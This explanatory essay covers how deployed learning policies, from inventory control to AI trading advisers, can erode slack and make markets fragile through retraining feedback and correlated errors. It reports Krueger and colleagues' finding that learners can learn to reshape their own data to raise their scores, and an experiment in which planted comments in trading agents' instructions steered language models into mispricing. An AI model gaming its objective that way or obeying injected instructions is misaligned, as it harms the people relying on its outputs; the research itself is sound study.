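Long delivery times make mistakes about demand more damaging, because goods ordered for the old conditions keep arriving after demand has changed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control under Regime-Switching Demand* (2026), a policy with memory of past demand did better than one without it, and its advantage grew with the delivery time.

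In some of Barati and Hu's scenarios, a policy can damage its own market. Each time the shop runs out, average demand falls by 10%, and each period without a shortage restores only 1%, so demand takes about 11 such periods to recover from one shortage. If shortages occur in more than about 9% of periods, demand tends to shrink toward a fifth of its normal level. Training in a market where customers always came back would not reward a policy for keeping the extra stock that prevents this.

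Alibaba uses a learned policy of this kind. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepStock* that since October 2025 the policy has ordered stock for every product that Alibaba itself sells on its shopping site Tmall, covering over a million combinations of product and warehouse. During a large rollout in April 2025, it cut the average time goods spent in stock by one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, while the share of days ending with a product out of stock didn't noticeably change. These results compare the policy with a simulation of the old system under the same conditions, not with a separate group of products.

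One month of results can't show whether the policy removed waste or useful slack. If better forecasts reduced the stock Alibaba needed, it could hold less without raising its risk of shortages. But the policy learns from about 90 days of past demand, in a simulation where every order arrives in full after a fixed delay and larger orders from Alibaba never cause suppliers to run short. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a policy designed for fixed delivery times may hold too little stock when those times vary a lot, although they judge that it has coped well in practice. They report no crisis, and their results don't establish that holding less stock has made Alibaba or its suppliers more fragile.

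### Suppressed variation in ecosystems

Managers can also remove slack by preventing small disturbances. Holling and Meffe (1996) argue in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* that agencies do this when they try to make nature predictable. The control often works at first, but it reduces the system's natural variation, leaving it less able to recover and more vulnerable to outside shocks.

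In forests, for example, small fires burn dead wood and leave gaps that later fires can't easily cross. If an agency puts out every small fire, the gaps close and the fuel builds up. Its records then show years of success, while the damage a large fire would do keeps growing. A policy trained on those records would learn that putting out every fire works.

Holling and Meffe trace the mistake to treating a complex system as if it were simple and its effects were proportional to their causes. They recommend keeping the important kinds and ranges of natural variation. This case fits the weak claim, because lightning or a careless camper still has to start the large fire. Some suppression is worthwhile, particularly near towns, so the argument allows for control but opposes removing all variation.

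### Skill that people stop using

People keep a skill by using it, and a machine's small failures give them a reason to practice. Suppose an insurance office receives 80 claims a day and its staff could handle 100 by hand. AI software takes over most of the work. Some staff leave, the rest get less practice, and after a few years they could handle only 60 by hand. Nobody notices, because all 80 claims still get processed. If the software then fails, the backlog grows by 20 claims a day. The office may need months to train people, whereas a fund that runs short of cash can sometimes raise more in a day.

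*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) uses Minsky's theory to model this process. Each person has a stock of skill and a stock of "cognitive debt", meaning work they produced with AI and couldn't reproduce or check themselves. Total debt divided by total skill is the economy's cognitive leverage. In normal times, people who hand more of their work to AI produce more. In a crisis, the AI becomes less reliable and each person's output falls in proportion to their debt.

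People in the model can't see the debt, so they judge the risk of a crisis by how often crises happen. After each period without one, they update their estimate by the rule

perceived risk next period = (1 − λ) × perceived risk now

where λ is how fast they learn. If λ were 5%, an estimate of 30% would fall to 18% after 10 quiet periods and to 0.5% after 80. As the estimate falls, people hand more work to AI. They practice less, their debt grows relative to their skill, and the true risk rises. In Meng's simulation, perceived risk starts at 30%, above the true risk, so the first part of its fall corrects an overestimate. Later the two lines cross. After a crisis, people under pressure to keep up their output may turn to AI even more, which raises their debt further.

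Meng proves that perceived risk falls while true risk rises, but only under several assumptions:

- People use the simple learning rule. Meng's introduction attributes the result to rational Bayesian updating, but Meng later explains that people who understood the process could infer the growing debt and wouldn't necessarily feel safer.
- Debt grows faster than skill fades. In the simulation the rates are 10% and 4% per period. The proof also leaves out deliberate practice, which repays debt in the model, so it applies only to people who do little of it.
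- Heavy use of AI makes AI worse, but not by enough to put people off. If AI keeps improving instead, people in the model rely on it more.

Under the model's last assumption, the chance of a crisis depends on cognitive leverage and on how few AI systems people share, but not on how good those systems are. Better AI might make real crises less common, but the model excludes this possibility.

The simulation also depends on an unlikely run of 80 periods without a crisis while the true risk rises. Even if that risk stayed at 5% per period, the chance of such a run would be less than 2%.

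The strong claim is true within the model because people's own choices make a crisis more likely. But Meng assumes this link instead of deriving it, and it suits some crises better than others. If fewer people can spot AI errors, the errors may build up until they cause a crisis, which would fit the strong claim. If office staff have forgotten how to process claims, a data center outage would do more damage but be no more likely, which fits only the weak claim.

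As evidence, Meng cites a 2023 field experiment in which consultants who used AI did worse than a control group on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This result suggests people trust AI too much on such tasks, but the experiment didn't measure whether they lost skill over time. Meng leaves open how large the effect is in practice, and nobody has yet shown that a deployed AI system has caused a crisis by eroding people's skills.

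## Retraining on data the policy has changed

A policy fitted to a calm sample goes out of date once its own trades change the market. Engineers usually deal with changed data by refitting the policy to recent data, deploying the new version and repeating the process. The policy can then learn some of what its first sample left out, including part of its own effect on prices. But each new version changes the market again, so the data used to train it may no longer match the market it trades in.

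### Models that change their own data

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction* (2021), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They describe this feedback with a distribution map, a function from the deployed model to the data that results. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data would be the same whichever model engineers deploy.

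Let θ stand for a model's parameters. Let *R*(φ, θ) be the average loss of model θ on the data that appear after engineers deploy model φ, where the loss measures how badly a model fits, such as its squared forecasting error. A model *s* is performatively stable if, for every other model θ,

*R*(*s*, *s*) ≤ *R*(*s*, θ)

In other words, no other model fits the data from its deployment better. A model *o* is performatively optimal if, for every θ,

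*R*(*o*, *o*) ≤ *R*(θ, θ)

Here each model is evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce. An engineer can check stability by retraining the model and seeing whether it changes. Optimality is harder to check because the engineer would need to know what data the untried models would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. After a certain signal, the forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ, so the forecast shifts the odds. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. If the forecaster starts with θ at zero and keeps retraining, θ moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. At that point the forecast of 75% matches how often heads comes up.

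This stable model is not optimal. Setting θ to one third lowers the average squared error slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183. The forecast becomes less accurate, at 83% when the true probability is 77%, but it also makes the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call this influence on the outcome steering, as opposed to learning. Retraining alone involves only learning, because it treats the latest data as fixed.

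### When retraining settles

In repeated retraining, each new model is the best fit to the data from the last one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The three constants describe the market's response and the loss function.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the model's parameters change by one unit, the data change by at most ε. The measure of change is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
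- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change by one unit.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning its minimum curvature. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model, so a small change in the data can't move the best model far.

The best model therefore moves at most β/γ units for each unit the data move, and the next model moves at most εβ/γ units for each unit the current one moves. After *t* rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the starting distance. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

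When the model is a single number fitted by least squares, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. This means that changing the estimate by one point must change the average outcome by less than one point.

Perdomo and colleagues show that all three assumptions are necessary. In their example with a linear loss, which has no curvature, retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data respond. They also show that retraining can fail if the loss isn't smooth or if ε is at or above γ/β.

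Perdomo and colleagues also tested retraining on a credit-scoring problem. The applicants' records were real, but the researchers assumed a formula for how applicants would change their behavior to get a better score. The test can therefore show how retraining depends on ε, but not how large ε is for a real lender, let alone a market.

### A leverage rule that never settles

An invented example shows how the theorem can fail in a market. A policy that controls enough money to affect the market sets its leverage to 40% divided by its estimate of volatility, so that the fund's equity should have a volatility of 40% a year. The market's volatility is 10% while the policy's leverage is at most 3, and 40% when its leverage is higher, because small price falls then force sales.

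The first training sample is calm, so the policy estimates volatility at 10% and sets leverage to 4. This pushes volatility up to 40%. Engineers retrain the policy on the new data, and it cuts leverage to 1. Volatility drops back to 10%, the next version returns to leverage of 4, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Each version fits its training data perfectly, yet the fund never reaches its target risk. Its equity has a volatility of 160% in the turbulent rounds and 10% in the calm ones.

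No single model is stable here. An estimate of 10% leads to volatility of 40%, and an estimate of 40% leads to volatility of 10%. Volatility is always one of these two figures, so no other estimate can be correct either.

The theorem fails because of the threshold at leverage of 3, which corresponds to a volatility estimate of 13.3%. Lowering the estimate from just above that figure to just below it barely changes the model but raises volatility by 30 points. No finite ε can describe such a jump. Margin calls and fixed risk limits create such thresholds in real markets. They also occur elsewhere, as when a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff.

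The performatively optimal estimate in this example is 13.3%, which keeps leverage at exactly 3 and volatility at 10%. Because that estimate is 3.3 points above actual volatility, an engineer who retrained the policy would lower the estimate to 10% to match the data and bring the turbulence back.

Removing the jump would not be enough to stop the cycle. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it continuously. Suppose volatility rises in a straight line from 10% at leverage of 3 to 40% at leverage of 4. There is then a stable model, with leverage of 3.10 and volatility of 12.9%. But near that point, lowering the estimate by one point raises volatility by about seven, and retraining settles there only if the rise is less than one. A policy that starts from the calm sample still alternates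 between leverage of 4 and 1.

### Markets with memory

The basic theory assumes that the data depend only on the current model, but in a market they also depend on past losses and debts. In 2022, Gavin Brown and colleagues extended the theory to systems with memory, in which the data each round are a weighted average of last round's data and the data the new model would produce alone. They proved that retraining converges under a similar limit on sensitivity.

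The invented example looks more like a financial cycle if volatility also depends on its previous level. Suppose that each round's volatility is halfway between the previous round's level and the level that the new leverage alone would produce. With the original threshold, a leverage of 3, the system settles into a four-round cycle.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
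| Volatility estimate | 26% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| Leverage | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Resulting volatility | 18% | 14% | 12% | 26% |

Leverage now rises for several rounds while volatility falls, and then one more increase in leverage sets off the turbulence. In the third round, the engineers would see three successively lower volatility figures, each consistent with the decision to borrow more.

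### Training on the whole history

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, found a way to guarantee a kind of stability for any distribution map, including ones with thresholds. Instead of relying on a single model, engineers would keep every version that training produced and deploy one at random each time. This mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture generated.

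The guarantee applies to any learning method with low regret. Regret is the method's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. It is low if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Fitting each new version to all past data achieves this if the loss is strongly convex. Training only on the latest data does not, as the alternating policy shows.

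In the leverage example, a policy that learns from all past data estimates volatility as the average of all figures so far, including the original 10%.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest data only: leverage | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Latest data only: resulting volatility | 40% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| All data: leverage | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 3 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
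| All data: resulting volatility | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 10% |

When the policy is retrained on all the data, its estimate approaches 13.3% and leverage approaches 3. This is a large improvement over a policy that is wrong every round, but the turbulence never ends. After each burst, calm rounds gradually lower the average until leverage passes 3 again, which happens once every nine rounds. One round at 40% and eight at 10% average 13.3%, so the estimate is right on average, and no other fixed estimate would have fitted the whole record better. The mixture is stable in Farina and Perdomo's sense even though the market keeps having crises.

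They point out that a stable mixture can also be optimal, as in a similar example of theirs where errors on either side of the threshold incur the same loss. In the leverage example, the errors are much larger on the turbulent side, and the mixture's average squared error is eight times that of the optimal estimate.

The guarantee also assumes that people respond to the model in use, rather than to the fact that a fund picks its models at random. The paper's learning methods need a convex loss, which deep neural networks generally don't have. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to systems with memory, where the stable object is the whole sequence of deployed models. Finding a single stable model is much harder, and they cite a 2026 proof that it can be computationally intractable once the market's response exceeds the limit in the original theorem, even without thresholds.

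### What retraining preserves

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied what a model learns when its own influence on the data is large. He assumed that part of each outcome doesn't depend on the model, and called this part the stable signal. On a video site, for instance, viewing time depends partly on the quality of a video and partly on how prominently the model displays it. If *f* is the current model, Hardt's formula for the next one is

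next model = (*a* × signal + *b* × *f*) / (1 + *d*)

where *a* is the strength of the signal, *b* is the strength of the model's influence and *d* is a penalty that the engineer adds to keep predictions small. Retraining converges when the size of *b* is less than 1 + *d*, so a large enough penalty can control any amount of influence. The final model is the signal multiplied by *a* / (1 + *d* − *b*).

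Suppose outcomes are 10% signal and 90% model influence. Without a penalty, the model converges to the signal, but it takes 22 rounds to remove 90% of the initial error. A penalty of 1 cuts that to three rounds, but the final predictions are an eleventh the size of the signal. Their order is still correct, which is enough for a site that only needs to rank its videos.

A leverage policy whose volatility estimates are all too low by the same proportion will rank assets correctly by risk but still borrow too much. A penalty that shrinks predictions towards zero makes this worse. In the invented example, a penalty of 1 would halve both volatility estimates, and leverage would alternate between 8 and 2 instead of 4 and 1. This is consistent with Hardt's theorem, which assumes that outcomes respond to the model linearly rather than at a threshold.

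Hardt applies the same idea to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If a fixed share of each round's data comes from a source the models can't affect, retraining converges to that source. A dominant trading policy has no such source of new data, because its trades move the prices it observes. It didn't affect prices from before its deployment, but those prices come from a market with less debt.

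### Stable models in fragile markets

The market may be fragile even if retraining settles on one model. In the earlier example of five funds with leverage of 4, forced selling made each price fall 1.2 times as large as the one before. With leverage of 3, the same formula gives 0.6, so each fall would be smaller than the last. If ordinary price moves are too small to force any sales, and volatility is 10% at either level of leverage, the policy from the previous example estimates 10%, sets leverage to 4 and then observes 10% again. It is performatively stable, so retraining leaves it unchanged until a price fall is large enough to force sales.

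Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the observed data never contradict the model. A stable model can still be a bad one. Suppose a bank's borrowers default 30% of the time at a high interest rate and 5% of the time at a low one. A model that predicts 30% and charges the high rate is stable, and so is one that predicts 5% and charges the low rate. Retraining will keep whichever of these models the bank starts with.

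The condition for convergence, that the policy has little influence on the data, offers limited protection against crises because influence is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is an average. Suppose a policy raises the monthly chance of a 20% price fall from 0.1% to 1%. Crises become ten times as common, but only 0.9% of months change, by about 20 percentage points each, so the average change is about 0.18 points. A policy could therefore easily meet the condition while making a crisis much more likely.

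Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close to each other when the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is strongly convex. But both are defined by the loss the engineer chose. If that loss is forecasting error, a model can be close to optimal however much other people lose in a crisis. When the proof's assumptions don't hold, stable models can be much worse than optimal ones. Farina and Perdomo cite examples in which stable models have the highest loss of any model, when each model is measured on the data it produces.

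In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model economy, each expert's strategy is already the best response to the market that all the strategies together create. Retraining would therefore not change the strategies, and the economy would still have crises.

### Policies that plan ahead

The models so far have made forecasts, which a fixed rule turns into decisions. In reinforcement learning, the policy chooses a series of actions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. Debmalya Mandal and colleagues extended performative prediction to this setting in 2023. In their version, deploying a policy can change both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between situations. They proved that a form of retraining converges if both respond weakly enough to the policy. Later work allows the environment to adjust gradually. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement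 Learning* (2025) notes that these retraining methods aim only for a stable policy, which may not be the best one.

Mixtures offer less protection here than they do for forecasts. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture is locally stable if changing its actions brings no gain when each situation is weighted by how often the current policies reach it. It is globally stable if no alternative policy would do better, even one that reaches different situations. Mandal proves that a suitable learning method approaches local stability however the environment responds. In some environments, no mixture comes close to global stability.

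In his example, a policy must survive a chain of steps to earn a reward. Suppose there are ten steps with two actions at each, one safe and one that ends the run 20% of the time. After each deployment, the environment makes the policy's favorite action the dangerous one. A mixture of policies that choose almost at random, half leaning slightly one way and half the other, survives about 35% of the time. Changing the action at any one step gains nothing on average, because that action is safe in half the runs and dangerous in the other half. The local test therefore misses the gain from choosing the same action at all ten steps, which would raise survival to about 55% because the policy would be completely safe in half the runs.

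The local test also gives no weight to situations that a policy never reaches, which is a weakness when the policy takes many steps in a row, as a trading policy does. A trading policy that has not yet been through a crisis can pass the test regardless of what it would do in one.

Mandal gets closer to global stability by assuming that the policy can change the environment's transition probabilities only slightly, but the remaining error can grow quickly as the policy plans further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one, and his guarantee is informative only if the policy changes those probabilities by less than about 0.01% in total. The guarantee is an upper limit on the error, so the method may do better in practice.

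### Learners that gain by changing their data

In the examples above, the changes to the data are a side effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learner learns to cause such changes because they improve its score. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by predicting its readers better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

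In one very simple test, a learner has to predict two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now in exchange for calmer data later. Ordinary training almost never led to this strategy, because each update was based only on the current error.

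Adding a second layer of selection, called population-based training, changed the result. Many learners train side by side, and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Learners that happened to calm their own data scored better and spread, even though the scoring rule hadn't changed. This happened more often in larger populations and with more frequent selection.

Selection wasn't always necessary. In another test, a learner played a game in which cooperating lowered its current reward but raised its next one. Krueger and colleagues set it to maximize only the immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. When trained with Q-learning, a standard method, it still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three out of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last action, so it tended to be cooperating when the rewards from earlier cooperation arrived.

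The same pattern appeared in a simulated news service. Population-based training improved accuracy, but it also changed readers' interests faster and more. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier changes. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news service.

A firm that runs many trading policies and copies the most successful ones is doing something similar to population-based training. If some of the policies calmed prices by always buying after small falls, they would produce a calm sample that made their own risk forecasts look unusually accurate, and the firm might copy them for that accuracy. This is a conjecture, since Krueger and colleagues did not study markets.

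### Traders who keep re-estimating risk

Economists studied this kind of feedback long before machine-learning researchers gave it a name. Branch and Evans (2011), in *Learning about Risk and Return*, modeled traders who repeatedly re-estimate both the price they expect and the risk of holding an asset. The traders will pay more for the asset if they expect a higher price next period, and less if they think it is riskier. They believe that prices follow the rule

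price = *k* + *c* × last price + noise

and they estimate *k* and *c* from past prices. If *c* is 0, prices vary around a constant level. If *c* is 1, every price change is permanent, which economists call a random walk. If *c* is above 1, prices grow explosively.

Traders' beliefs affect demand, and therefore how prices behave. Branch and Evans map the rule that traders believe prices follow to the rule that prices then actually follow. With their discount factor of 0.95, a believed value of *c* produces an actual value of 0.95*c*². Their map plays the same role as the distribution map, and a belief that it leaves unchanged is like a performatively stable model.

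There are two such beliefs, *c* = 0 (the normal state) and *c* = 1.053 (an endless bubble). If traders believe that *c* is 0.5, the actual value is 0.24, so new data pull their estimate down towards 0. If they believe that it is 1.1, the actual value is 1.15, and their estimate rises further. A belief in a random walk (*c* = 1) is nearly self-fulfilling, since the actual value is then 0.95. Traders would need a long sample to notice the difference, so they can hold this belief for a long time.

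Traders' estimates of risk can start a bubble. In one simulation, Branch and Evans started the market in its normal state and then set all outside shocks to zero. With no surprises in the price, traders lowered their estimate of risk and paid more for the asset. The price rose slowly, which traders took as evidence that price changes persist. After about 80 periods, their data fitted a random walk. Later, their estimate of *c* passed 1.053 and the price rose sharply. The large price changes then raised their estimate of risk, which reduced demand and stopped the rise. Once the price began to fall, traders expected it to keep falling, and it crashed before eventually returning to normal.

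This is good evidence that the strong claim can be true in a model, because the traders' own learning caused a crash with the outside shocks switched off. But calm was only one of several conditions that led to large price swings. Without shocks, the price took 132 periods to reach one and a half times its normal level. A steady run of bad shocks halved it in only 32 periods, though long runs of identical bad shocks are rare and small shocks are common. In the simulations with random shocks, the first large departure from normal was often a crash instead of a bubble.

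If traders knew the correct rule, the price would average about 8.7 and stay between 6.6 and 10.8 more than 99.7% of the time. In one simulation where traders had to learn the rule, the price was in that range less than 40% of the time. The result depended on how quickly traders discounted old data. Branch and Evans kept the speed of learning about prices fixed and varied how much weight traders gave the newest observation when estimating risk.

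| Weight on newest observation | Periods for an observation's weight to halve | Typical simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | Price stays close to normal |
| 0.01 | 69 | Price drifts slowly, with no bubbles or crashes |
| 0.02 | 34 | About 2,200 normal periods, then three crashes and a bubble |
| 0.04 | 17 | About 1,600 normal periods, then almost constant bubbles and crashes |

Traders who gave all past data equal weight would tend to return to the normal state after small disturbances. This agrees with the leverage example, where learning from the whole history made turbulence less frequent. But funds have a good reason to discount old data, because markets also change for reasons unrelated to the funds' own trading. Learning about risk very slowly can also be dangerous once a bubble has started. In another simulation without shocks, traders gave the newest observation a weight of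 only 0.0001 when estimating risk, so their estimate rose too slowly to stop the bubble and the price grew without limit.

Branch and Evans chose their settings to make the mechanism easy to see, not to match a real market. They estimate that the model produces a bubble about once a century, a frequency they call unrealistic. Other settings made bubbles more frequent but also made simulated prices very noisy.

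Their traders also face no margin calls or leverage limits, so a higher estimate of risk makes them want to sell but never forces them to. In Aymanns and Farmer's leverage cycle, a higher estimate forces banks to sell. The comparison suggests that repeated learning from recent prices can produce booms and crashes without forced selling, and that debt adds a second way for the same mistake to spread.

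## When many deployed policies act alike

A policy can only disturb its market if it controls enough money to move prices, and most policies don't. Suppose the fund from the opening example sells all $40 million of its bonds in a market where $1 billion of those bonds trades each day. The sale is 4% of a day's trading, and other investors can probably absorb it without much change in the price. The same is true if a hundred such funds sell on different days, but if they all sell on the same day, they have to find buyers for $4 billion of bonds, four times the usual daily amount.

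The danger therefore depends on how closely the policies' decisions match, as well as on how much money they control.

### How shared errors add up

Every policy sometimes buys or sells too much by mistake. Suppose there are *N* policies, each policy's error has variance σ², and the correlation between any two policies' errors is ρ. The variance of their combined error is the sum of *N* variances, each σ², and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average error:

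variance of average error = (1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

The term (1 − ρ)σ² / *N* shrinks as the number of policies, *N*, grows, because one policy's excess buying offsets another's excess selling. The term ρσ² does not depend on *N*.

Suppose each fund's error has a standard deviation of $1 million. The table shows the effect on the market, measured as the standard deviation of all the funds' errors combined.

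| Correlation between errors | 1 fund | 100 funds | 10,000 funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| 0.1 | $1 million | $33 million | $3.2 billion |
| 0.5 | $1 million | $71 million | $7.1 billion |

A correlation of 0.1 between two funds' errors would be hard to notice, but among 10,000 funds it makes the combined error about 32 times as large as it would be if the funds were independent. In a very large group of policies with correlation ρ, errors average out only as well as they would among 1/ρ independent policies, or about two when the correlation is 0.5.

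Correlation also makes agents more likely to lose money at the same time. Aldridge and Krawciw illustrate this with a simulation of two agents whose returns depend partly on a shared signal and partly on each agent's own random noise. Both agents lose money in the same period 39.2% of the time in calm conditions and 79.3% of the time under stress.

Aldridge and Krawciw chose the simulation's settings to produce these percentages. They set each agent's chance of a loss at 60% in calm conditions and 85% under stress, and raised the correlation between the agents' returns from 0.21 to 0.81. Even two agents with independent returns would both lose 36% of the time in calm conditions and 72% under stress, so nearly all of the increase in joint losses would appear without any shared signal. The agents' trades also have no effect on prices, so the simulation can't test whether similar policies cause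 losses.

### How alike language models trade

Researchers have begun to measure the correlation between real AI systems. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between the asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, the researchers averaged five answers per scenario, then used a regression to remove the part of its trading that the price gap explained. They call that part corrective because it pushes the price toward the true value. They then compared the remaining part across all 21 pairs of models.

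The remaining trades were correlated, and more strongly between more capable models. Ross and colleagues measured capability with two general benchmarks, neither of which tests trading. Depending on the benchmark, capability and a shared developer together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs of models. Sharing a developer made no clear difference, so buying models from several companies may provide less variety than it seems to.

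The variance of a single model's remaining trades was 0.021, of which 0.010 would remain however many models were averaged. By the formula above, this implies an average correlation of about 0.48. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of failures in AI trading systems, cites a case with even less independence, in which ten language models forecasting in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. This implies a correlation of about 0.68.

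The 0.010 warrants caution for several reasons. Ross and colleagues point out that the remaining trades are not necessarily mistakes. If two models both buy because analysts make a good case, their trades count as correlated even though both decisions are sensible. Averaging five answers also removes some of each model's randomness, so single trades would probably be less alike. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Seven models are also few for a general claim about capability.

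### When agreement helps and when it harms

Ross and colleagues also tested language models trading with each other in a simulated market for one asset. The asset's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and drops to 90 after two-thirds. Some traders buy and sell at random. The others are copies of one language model. Each copy is given the price, its own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value.

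For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced more of the random traders. With only language models trading, the average gap was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three, but it traded most cautiously and so corrected the price most slowly. The models' agreement was useful here because they were all responding to roughly correct information.

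The researchers then added eight comments to every trader's instructions in every round, all claiming that the estimate of true value was 25 to 30% too high and telling the trader to use a lower figure. Language models now made the price less accurate instead of more accurate. With no random traders left, the average gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price toward the true value, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. With neutral comments, all of the models' orders had done so.

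This is good evidence that a shared mistake can turn stabilizing traders into destabilizing ones, but weaker evidence about how often models would make such a mistake on their own. The experiment imposed the correlation by using comments to instruct every trader to make the same error. Each market also contained only one language model, and Ross and colleagues did not vary the number of traders, so they have not yet tested in a market whether the 0.010 persists as that number grows. None of the models learned from a calm sample or borrowed more as volatility fell.

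### Similar opinions and similar risk rules

Policies can favor the same assets, and they can follow the same rules for when to sell. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) separates the effects of these two similarities in a simulated stock market where AI advisers manage money for many clients.

Kohli estimated how alike the advisers' opinions would be by combining the correlation of 0.48 from Ross and colleagues with usage data showing that one company had 80.5% of the chatbot market in September 2026. Kohli also assumed that 40% of the variation in advice came from each client's personal circumstances. The resulting correlation is about 0.49, so however many clients there are, their opinions are equivalent to those of about two independent investors. Spreading the clients evenly across a very large number of companies would raise the equivalent number of investors only to 3.5.

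In the simulation, the advisers caused little selling across the whole market despite having so little independence. Their opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, which crowded clients into the same shares. When the advisers managed 5% of the market, their own trading lowered share prices by at least 1.41% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Replacing the dominant company with ten equal ones left this figure almost unchanged.

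The market-wide selling came from the advisers' risk rules. Half of the clients had a rule that cut their holdings when volatility rose, and 30% had one that halved their holdings after a 15% loss. These rules made many clients sell part of every holding in the same few days. When Kohli gave the clients different settings for the rules, the 1.41% figure fell by about half.

A model that misread the news did more damage when its company had most of the clients. A five-day error at a company with 80% of clients lowered the market by 1.05%, while the same error at one of ten equal companies lowered it by 0.19%. Spreading clients across several companies therefore limits the damage from one company's mistakes, but not from a rule that all of them follow.

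Kohli also replayed past crashes with AI advisers managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 replay, the advisers deepened a 39.7% fall by 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 replay, they made the final low slightly less severe because they had sold early and begun buying again before the bottom. The advisers seem to do the most damage when prices fall quickly.

The replays and the main simulation both take their shocks from recorded share prices, so they support only the weak claim that similar policies make an outside shock worse. They show little about how the exposure builds up, because the advisers cannot borrow and, in calm markets, their risk rules only let them return to their normal holdings. The advisers are also sets of fixed rules rather than language models, and nobody yet knows what share of the market such advisers will manage.

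The simulation shows how poorly ordinary data can reveal this kind of risk. The market's volatility was 19.5% a year without AI advisers and 19.7% with advisers managing 15% of the market, although the advisers' trading lowered prices by at least 2.16% in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

### How similar policies might hide a build-up

Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, propose how similar policies could build up large positions as well as sell them together. According to their first hypothesis, similar models tend to forecast in the same direction, which smooths price trends and lowers the estimate of volatility, so every policy takes a larger position. The positions grow slowly because trading is costly, so nobody notices how large they have become. When a shock raises the volatility estimate, the policies all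 sell at once.

In their model, each policy chooses its position *D* in period *t* by the rule

*D*(*t*) = (*f* + *c* · *D*(*t* − 1)) / (γσ² + *c*)

where *f* is the forecast return, σ² is the estimated variance, γ is risk aversion and *c* is the cost of changing the position. The cost includes the policy's own estimate of how far its trades move the price. A fixed limit caps the size of the position.

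If the forecast and the variance stay the same, the position settles at *f* / (γσ²), the standard position rule from portfolio theory. The trading cost affects only how quickly the policy gets there. Each period, the policy closes a fraction γσ² / (γσ² + *c*) of the gap between its current position and its target, so it adjusts faster when volatility is higher.

For example, a policy with a forecast return of 4%, risk aversion of 2 and a trading cost of 0.08 holds a position of 0.5 times its wealth at 20% volatility. If the volatility estimate falls to 10%, the target rises to 2, and the policy closes a fifth of the remaining gap in each period. Its position grows to 0.8, then 1.04, and reaches 1.84 after ten periods. If the estimate then jumps to 30%, the target drops to 0.22, and the policy cuts its position to 0.72 in a single period, selling more than four-fifths of what it bought over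 the previous ten. It would sell less if it also accounted for the increase in trading costs. With the cost doubled to 0.16, the position would drop only to 0.98.

The model's volatility estimate makes a steady rise look safe. It measures how much returns vary around their recent average, so if a price rises by exactly 1% every day, the estimate shrinks toward zero. This happens even if the policies' own buying causes the rise.

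Qiu and Han have not yet shown that any of this happens. Their draft describes the model and a series of experiments but reports no simulation results. Its conclusion refers to "the existence of a positive critical representation threshold" as though they had found one, but the threshold is another of their hypotheses. It is a level of similarity beyond which crashes would become much more likely.

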